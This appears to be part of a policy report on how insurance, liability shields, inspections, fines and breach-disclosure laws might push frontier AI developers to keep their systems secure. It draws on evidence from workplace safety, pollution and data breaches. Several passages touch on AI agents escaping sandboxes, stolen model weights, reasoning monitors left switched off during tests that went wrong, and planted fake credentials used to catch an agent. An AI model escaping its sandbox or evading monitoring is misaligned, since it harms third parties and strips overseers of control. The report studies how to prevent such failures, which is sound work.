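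Spreading the cost can also weaken the incentive to take care (moral hazard). Friedman's simplest answer is to make the responsible company spend everything it has before the others pay anything. Its owners would then lose the whole company with or without cost-sharing, so their incentives would be no worse than they are now, but not much better. Any improvement in the $50 billion developer's behaviour would have to come from pressure by its rivals.

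A limit on each developer's share seems essential, because without one a single catastrophe could bankrupt the careful developers along with the careless one. As Friedman acknowledges, the scheme also depends on courts first finding somebody liable. It would therefore do little for victims of stolen weights.

### What cyber insurers ask, and what they can check

Supporters of compulsory insurance hope that insurers will inspect developers and charge the careless ones more. The American government once hoped for the same in ordinary computer security. In October 2012 the Department of Homeland Security gathered experts in Washington to discuss how to help the cyber insurance market grow, on the theory that insurers would learn which precautions worked and reward customers who took them.

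According to Schwarcz and Wolff (2025), in *Why Liability and Insurance Won't Save AI*, the cyber insurance market grew but mostly didn't bring the other expected benefits. A company that wants cover fills in a long questionnaire about whether it encrypts its data, installs software updates promptly, has a plan for incidents and requires a second proof of identity at login (multi-factor authentication). Insurers sometimes insist on particular precautions, but they have trouble checking that customers set them up properly and keep them running. For example, a company may require the second proof for most accounts but forget the old ones. Most insurers therefore set the price largely by a customer's revenue and industry, so better security saves the customer little.

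Insurers sometimes discover that a customer misdescribed its security only when the customer makes a claim. In 2022 the insurer Travelers sued an Illinois electronics company, International Control Services, after a ransomware attack on the company. Travelers said the company had claimed to protect its systems with multi-factor authentication but used it only for its firewall. The two sides agreed to cancel the policy. The lawsuit probably made other customers answer insurers' questions more carefully, but it came too late to prevent the attack.

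The Hugging Face intrusion shows that a questionnaire might have revealed little about a frontier developer. If asked in June 2026 whether it had tools to monitor its models' reasoning for misconduct, OpenAI could truthfully have said yes, even though it had not switched them on for the tests that went wrong.

Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* credits nervous insurers with helping to make multi-factor authentication standard. Trout points out that an insurer can refuse to cover customers without basic protections even if it can't price finer differences in security. Trout also finds that cyber insurers have priced their total risk fairly well. In 2017, the year of the WannaCry and NotPetya attacks, they paid out only about 32 per cent of what they collected in premiums. That is reassuring about insurers' ability to pay claims, but it is a poor measure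 of whether their customers became any safer.

Frontier AI may also be easier to inspect than the whole cyber market. An insurer with thousands of small customers can't afford to send engineers to each, and competitors can poach customers whose security it has paid to improve. An insurer that covers five or six developers for billions of dollars apiece has a strong reason to examine them closely, as the nuclear pool does. Trout would therefore require developers to buy catastrophe-only cover of at least about $2 billion from a single specialised insurer, preferably one they own jointly. They could not use a captive, an insurance company owned by the business it insures, because it would have little independence from its parent.

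Schwarcz and Wolff doubt that any insurer will have the necessary data or expertise, and would rather have regulators require tests, audits and incident reports now. The two approaches are compatible, since insurers could use mandatory incident reports to set prices and regulators could use insurers' inspections. But relying on insurers alone to enforce a security standard would be risky, because they have so far failed to do so in a simpler field.

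### Attacks by states

Insurers are especially reluctant to cover attacks by state hackers, the

attackers frontier developers worry about most. In June 2017 Russian military hackers released NotPetya, a destructive program aimed at Ukraine that spread around the world. The drug company Merck claimed about $1.4 billion from its property insurers, who refused to pay because the policies excluded "hostile or warlike action". In 2023 a New Jersey appeals court ruled for Merck, finding that the exclusion did not extend to an attack on a company's computers far from any fighting. The parties settled in January 2024.

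Since March 2023, Lloyd's of London has required cyber policies sold in its market to exclude losses from war and from state-backed attacks that seriously impair a country's security or ability to function. Schwarcz and Wolff report that many cyber insurers now exclude state-sponsored attacks and attacks on critical infrastructure.

Quiet espionage might still be covered despite the Lloyd's exclusion, because copying a developer's weights does not stop a country from functioning. A later attack using the stolen model could do so, and might therefore be excluded. Legislators who required AI developers to carry insurance would have to specify which of these events the policy must cover. Otherwise developers would be uninsured in the cases where they were least likely to be able to pay the damages themselves. Price-Anderson has a similar gap for acts of war, but that gap matters less because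 military attacks on reactors are much rarer than espionage.

### What insurers cover now

Until recently, most policies didn't mention AI. An ordinary liability policy might cover an injury in which AI played a part, and courts usually interpret unclear wording in the customer's favour. Insurers are now clarifying the wording, mostly in their own favour. *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Jergler, 2026) reported in July that insurers were preparing to exclude AI risks. *Why your clients probably aren’t covered for AI* (Lucas, 2026) reported that by November exclusions were spreading through general liability and professional policies, and that most customers had not checked theirs.

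Rosanes (2026), in *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered*, describes insurers as divided over AI and says policies that don't mention it are likely to end in disputes. John Doyle, chief executive of the insurance broker Marsh, warned in October that a broad AI exclusion could create "real confusion and uncertainty" (Saini, 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*). If ordinary business software contains AI, an insurer could try to apply such an exclusion to almost any claim.

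Part of the trouble is that insurers don't know which models their customers run, for what purpose, or whether the safeguards those customers describe exist. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* cites a 2025 assessment that generative AI fails three of the nine tests insurers use to decide whether a risk is insurable, and struggles with five more. The lack of information is the worst failure. Start-ups such as Armilla AI, Testudo and the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, Trout's employer, are trying to fill the gap with specialised policies.

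AI developers have trouble buying enough insurance. The Financial Times reported in 2025 that OpenAI could not buy as much insurance as its potential lawsuits might require, according to EconoFact, and some AI companies have considered setting aside investors' money instead. Anthropic's insurance did not fully cover its $1.5 billion copyright settlement (Sellers, 2026, *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*). In its October 2026 filing to sell shares to the public, Anthropic warned that even the whole insurance industry might lack the capacity or expertise to cover a severe AI incident, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026). The warning is consistent with what insurers have been doing, although companies list even remote risks in such filings.

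AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) suggests raising the money from investors through catastrophe bonds. Buyers earn a high rate of interest but lose their money if a defined disaster happens. Alphabet already uses these bonds for earthquakes. An earthquake has a magnitude that anyone can look up, and an AI bond would need an equally clear trigger. A confirmed break-in by an AI agent at an outside company might qualify, but the secret theft of a model would not.

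### Protection in exchange for oversight

Most of these schemes make developers pay for more of the harm. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) instead proposes shielding developers from some claims if they accept supervision. The government would license several private bodies, each with its own methods and standards. A developer could choose to join one, and that body would check that the developer met a heightened standard of care. In return, the developer would be immune from tort claims by people harmed when a customer misused its model.

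Ball argues that technology moves too fast for a single government regulator, and that competing private bodies would find better ways to supervise it. The bodies would oversee the whole company, including models it uses only internally. The FRONTIER Act's verification organisations resemble these bodies, but the bill would require the largest developers to use them.

As proposed, the shield would have little effect on security failures. A thief is not a customer, and an escaped agent has no user who misused it, so victims of either could still sue. A legislature that wanted to extend the shield to security failures should treat theft and escape differently. People harmed with stolen weights would almost certainly lose their lawsuits anyway, so the shield would take little from them. But it would take a fairly good claim from people harmed by an escaped agent, and remove a strong reason for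 the developer to keep its sandbox secure.

The main danger, as with paid auditors, is that developers would choose the most lenient supervisor. Ball proposes safeguards, including government oversight of the private bodies, but those bodies would still depend on developers for their income. If a body missed a serious failing, the developer's poor security could harm people who would then be unable to sue. It would be fairer to require developers protected from lawsuits to pay into a compensation fund, and to remove that protection if they broke the security rules, as oil companies lose their liability cap. The fund would compensate people harmed by careful developers, who would still be protected from ruinous lawsuits.

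## Whether inspections, fines and disclosure reduce accidents and breaches

The case for inspecting AI developers, fining them and making them disclose breaches depends on companies becoming safer in response. AI laws are too new to test this, but economists have tested it on factories, paper mills and companies that lose customers' data. The results are much better for some measures than for others.

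### Inspections

Safety inspectors often visit workplaces that have just had an accident, so a simple comparison can make inspections appear to cause injuries. Injuries also tend to fall back to normal after a bad year even without an inspection, which can make inspections look more effective than they are. Researchers could avoid both problems in California because its workplace regulator randomly chose some firms in dangerous industries for inspection between 1996 and 2006.

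Levine, Michael Toffel and Matthew Johnson compared 409 randomly inspected firms with 409 similar firms in the same industries and regions. Levine described the results to Congress in *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss* (2012). Injuries fell by 9.4 per cent at the inspected firms relative to the others, and the cost of compensating injured workers fell by 26 per cent. The improvement lasted at least five years, and the researchers found no loss of jobs or sales.

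The researchers did not have the list from which the regulator drew its sample, so they had to pick the comparison firms themselves. For that reason, the US Department of Labor rated the evidence as moderate in a review with the same title. Each firm also had only one site, which makes it quite unlike a frontier developer.

A larger trial avoided the problem with the comparison group and found a smaller effect. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the federal workplace regulator, used a lottery to decide which of the most hazardous workplaces to inspect. Arnold Ventures' *A Randomized Controlled Trial of Workplace Health and Safety Inspections*, a summary by the trial's funder, covers 13,251 workplaces between 2001 and 2010. Workplaces picked by the lottery had 3 per cent fewer injuries that kept someone off work than those not picked. The difference just missed the usual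 standard of statistical significance (p = 0.07).

*Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting* (Johnson, Levine and Toffel, 2023) puts the reduction at 9 per cent over five years. Part of the gap between this and the 3 per cent figure probably arises because OSHA later inspected about a quarter of the workplaces the lottery had passed over, so the simple comparison understates the effect of an inspection. The 3 per cent figure is still safer to rely on, because the researchers had committed to that method in advance. Inspections look cheap even on the cautious estimates. Each cost OSHA about $3,400 and prevented 0.8 serious injuries, which works out at roughly $4,250 per injury prevented.

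### Fines and the companies next door

American paper mills have to report their water pollution every month, so researchers can see violations whether or not an inspector has visited. Shimshack and Ward (2005), in *Regulator Reputation, Enforcement, and Environmental Compliance*, studied 217 mills from 1988 to 1996. In the year after a regulator fined one mill, the violation rate across the state fell by about two-thirds. The other mills improved almost as much as the fined mill, apparently because they had learned that the regulator was willing to impose fines. The reduction in violations at these other mills shrank from 64 per cent in the first year to 27 per cent in the second.

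Formal orders and notices without a fine had no detectable effect. An extra inspection reduced violations, but much less than an extra fine did. The size of the fine mattered little, since a fine 10 per cent larger reduced violations by only about 1 per cent more.

Shimshack and Ward found no sign that mills reported more pollution when an inspector was present, which would have suggested that they were responding to fines by hiding it. A more serious concern is that only eight of the 23 regulators in the study fined any mill for these pollutants, so the large effect depends on what happened in a few places.

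Other research on pollution has reached similar conclusions. Gray and Shimshack (2011), in *The Effectiveness of Environmental Monitoring and Enforcement*, reviewed mostly American evidence and found that inspections and penalties reduced later violations, both at the punished plant and at others, and reduced pollution itself. According to The Regulatory Review's *Environmental Enforcement* (2012), Gray and Shimshack also found that some plants already within their limits cut their emissions further when a neighbour was fined, and that raising the maximum fine for hazardous-waste offences made violations less likely. Shimshack adds in *Environmental Enforcement and Compliance* that deterrence has limits and cannot explain everything polluters do.

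### Naming violators

In 2009 OSHA adopted a standard rule to send a press release to local newspapers and the trade press when an inspection led to penalties of at least $40,000, or $45,000 in some regions. Where the threshold was $40,000, a workplace facing $39,000 in penalties was probably much like one facing $41,000, but only the second got a press release. *Regulation by Shaming* (Johnson, 2020) used this difference to measure how publicity affected other workplaces.

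In *Regulation by Shaming* (American Economic Association, 2020), Johnson found that after OSHA issued a press release about a workplace, others in the same industry within five kilometres had 73 per cent fewer violations, and also fewer injuries. He calculates that OSHA would need 210 extra inspections to improve compliance as much as one press release did. A 2017 draft of the paper put the number at 40 or more, so the estimate is best treated as a rough guide.

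The improvement appeared only where unions were strong. Johnson argues that workers who read about violations at a nearby plant can demand changes from their own employer if they have some bargaining power. Bad publicity seems to work when it reaches people who can penalize the company.

Shoppers may not punish a retailer for a breach. In September 2014 Home Depot acknowledged that hackers had taken 56 million card numbers. *Sound and Fury, Signifying Nothing?* (Hydari, Liang and Telang, 2024) compared 188 Home Depot stores within three miles of a Lowe's, its main rival, with 114 that were not. If customers wanted to punish Home Depot, the stores near a Lowe's should have lost more business, but the study found no such difference over the next ten weeks or so. The sales figures are too noisy to rule out a loss of up to 16 per cent, but the more precise count of visits makes a drop in visits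 of more than about 5 per cent unlikely.

Investors seem to care more. Companies' share prices fell by about 1 per cent on average in the days after 25 announcements of GDPR fines. The fall almost always cost shareholders far more than the fine. A developer that sells shares to the public, as Anthropic plans to, would face the same pressure.

### Laws that make companies disclose breaches

California's breach-notification law took effect in 2003, and the other states followed one by one until 2018. Researchers can therefore compare states that had a law with states that did not yet have one. Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti (2011), *Do data breach disclosure laws reduce identity theft?*, made this comparison using identity-theft reports to the Federal Trade Commission. Three later studies have conflicting findings: Kesari (2024), *Do Data Breach Notification Laws Work?*; Vaaler and Greenwood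 (2023), *Do US State Breach Notification Laws Decrease Firm Data Breaches?*; and *Privacy Breaches and the Effect of Customer Notification* (2024).

| Study | What it measured | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Romanosky and colleagues | Identity-theft reports by state, 2002–2009 | 6.1% fewer with a law |
| Kesari | Identity-theft reports by state since 2000, by type of law | 3–5% fewer with a basic law; about 10% fewer if companies must also tell a state regulator; 5% more if they must disclose even low-risk breaches |
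| Vaaler and Greenwood | Breaches and identity theft by state, 2005–2019 | No significant change in either |
| *Privacy Breaches and the Effect of Customer Notification* | Breaches at individual companies | Significantly fewer with a law |

The positive results are fairly small and depend on the period studied. Schneier's *State Data Breach Notification Laws* reports that an early version of the Romanosky study, with data up to 2007, found a reduction of only 2 per cent.

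Vaaler and Greenwood found no significant improvement in a database of more than 9,000 breaches, including when they looked separately at hacking, employees' mistakes, and laws that let victims sue. They did find less identity theft in the years to 2010, as Romanosky and colleagues had, but not over the whole period.

Vaaler and Greenwood estimate that a law reduced the number of breaches by about 4 per cent, with a margin of error running from a 24 per cent fall to a 21 per cent rise. They describe their null results as precisely estimated, but that range is too wide to justify the description. They could easily have failed to detect the effect of a law that prevented one breach in ten.

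Some evidence suggests that companies changed their behaviour. *Privacy Breaches and the Effect of Customer Notification* found that companies subject to breach-notification laws were more likely to appoint executives who specialise in IT and to fix weaknesses in their computer controls. After California's law passed, companies based there ran web-server software that was about 2 per cent newer than it would otherwise have been, an improvement too small to hinder hackers much.

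Kesari's comparison of different breach-disclosure laws is probably the most useful for AI. Requiring companies to tell a regulator about breaches did more good than requiring them to tell only customers, perhaps because a regulator can investigate, while customers can do little except watch their bank accounts. Requiring companies to disclose trivial breaches was counterproductive, although that finding may only reflect people reporting more identity theft when they get more warning letters.

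European evidence on fines is harder to interpret. The University of East Anglia reports research showing that American companies subject to the GDPR became less likely to report a breach after the law took effect in 2018, mainly because they reported fewer cases of hacking and malware. The proposed explanation is that the companies had invested more in security. France's data-protection regulator, CNIL (2025), estimates that the GDPR's requirement to notify people of breaches prevented between €585 million and €1.4 billion of losses from identity theft across the EU, though it has an interest in finding that the law it enforces works. Neither result isolates the effect of fines, because the GDPR introduced large fines together with security and reporting duties.

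### When more reports mean fewer breaches

Fewer reported breaches may mean that companies are more secure or that they are hiding more. Reported breaches can also rise while actual breaches fall. Suppose companies suffer 100 breaches a year and report 20 per cent of them. If a new law cuts breaches to 80 and raises the reporting rate to 50 per cent, reported breaches double from 20 to 40, and the law appears to have made the problem worse.

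American factories saw a similar effect after OSHA fined a few large plants millions of dollars in the late 1980s for keeping poor injury records. According to Levine, reported injury rates at very large plants then more than doubled, although the work had presumably not become twice as dangerous. Levine, Toffel and Johnson therefore counted injuries from workers' compensation claims, because an OSHA inspection gives a firm no new reason to record those differently. Vaaler and Greenwood faced the same problem because 14 states began publishing lists of breaches during the period they studied. They repeated their analysis with data from other sources.

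AI regulators will have this problem from the start, because a developer with few recorded incidents might have good sandboxes or might not be looking for incidents. A sharp rise in developers' reports in the first year of a reporting law would be weak evidence that the law had failed, and may be a sign that it is working.

Regulators could get a better measure by testing developers directly, because a company could not improve its result just by not reporting incidents. For example, a regulator could plant a fake credential in a test environment and time how long the developer takes to notice an agent using it.

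### Disasters are too rare to count

The studies of inspections and fines measure common events, such as injuries and excess pollution. Industrial-accident regimes exist mainly to prevent rare disasters, and it is much harder to show that they do.

Europe's Seveso directive covers some 12,000 sites, which together have roughly 30 major accidents a year. If a stricter rule prevented one in ten of these accidents, researchers would need about 50 years of data before the change and 50 years after it to have a good chance of detecting the improvement, because the total varies by five or six from year to year by chance. In the United States, the Environmental Protection Agency's Risk Management Program took effect at existing sites across the country in June 1999, so there was no similar group of sites without the rules to compare them with. Any later fall in chemical accidents could have been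 due to the rules, better equipment or the closure of old plants.

Common accidents are not always a good guide to rare ones. Before the Texas City explosion in 2005, BP took improving injury rates at its American refineries as a sign that they were safe. An independent panel led by James Baker, a former secretary of state, concluded in 2007 that this had been a mistake. Preventing falls and cuts requires different precautions from preventing explosions. Similarly, a developer could get much better at stopping employees from clicking on malicious links without making its sandbox any stronger.

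### What carries over to a handful of AI developers

The evidence is strongest for inspections, and they should be easier to use on frontier developers than on factories. American workplace inspectors reach fewer than 1 per cent of the country's 8 million workplaces in a year, but a regulator responsible for half a dozen developers could visit all of them every month. Visits would have to be frequent because a developer may rebuild its test systems several times a year. The benefits of a workplace inspection lasted five years in California, but guard rails stay in place once installed. Inspectors would also need to know what to look for, and a flaw in a sandbox is harder to recognise than a missing guard rail.

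The evidence from the paper mills suggests that fining a developer soon matters more than waiting for a case that justifies a very large fine. There are so few frontier developers that all of them would hear about the first fine within hours. The evidence also suggests that warning letters will achieve little unless fines follow, which is a reason to worry about a regulator that prefers to keep talking to developers instead of fining them.

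The mills' weak response to larger fines was measured only within the range of fines they faced, so it doesn't show that the $1 million caps in the American state laws are high enough. A developer may save tens of millions of dollars by neglecting its security. Shimshack and Ward also treat a mill's violations as choices, because accidental ones are unusual. A developer controls its security spending but not its attackers' skill, so even a well-designed fine would probably reduce breaches by less than fines reduced the mills' pollution.

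Publicity would lose much of its advantage over inspections if applied to frontier developers. One press release could have the same effect as 210 inspections because it reached many workplaces that OSHA would never have visited, whereas a regulator would visit every frontier developer. Publicity would also have to reach people with some power over the company. Most people who use a chatbot are probably no more likely to leave over a breach than Home Depot's customers were. Large business customers might be, since a breach at their supplier can expose their own data, as Uber and Notion found. Engineers might be too, because developers compete hard to hire them. A public report of which controls had failed would be more useful to these groups than an announcement that an incident had occurred.

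Researchers will never have enough developers to repeat the OSHA lottery with whole companies. But each developer runs many tests, so a regulator could pick test environments at random for close inspection and later compare how well they and the others withstand an attack. Staff who work on both groups might carry improvements from one to the other, which would make inspections look less effective than they are. Even so, a regulator would learn more about sandbox inspections from a year of such trials than from decades of watching whether disasters become less frequent.
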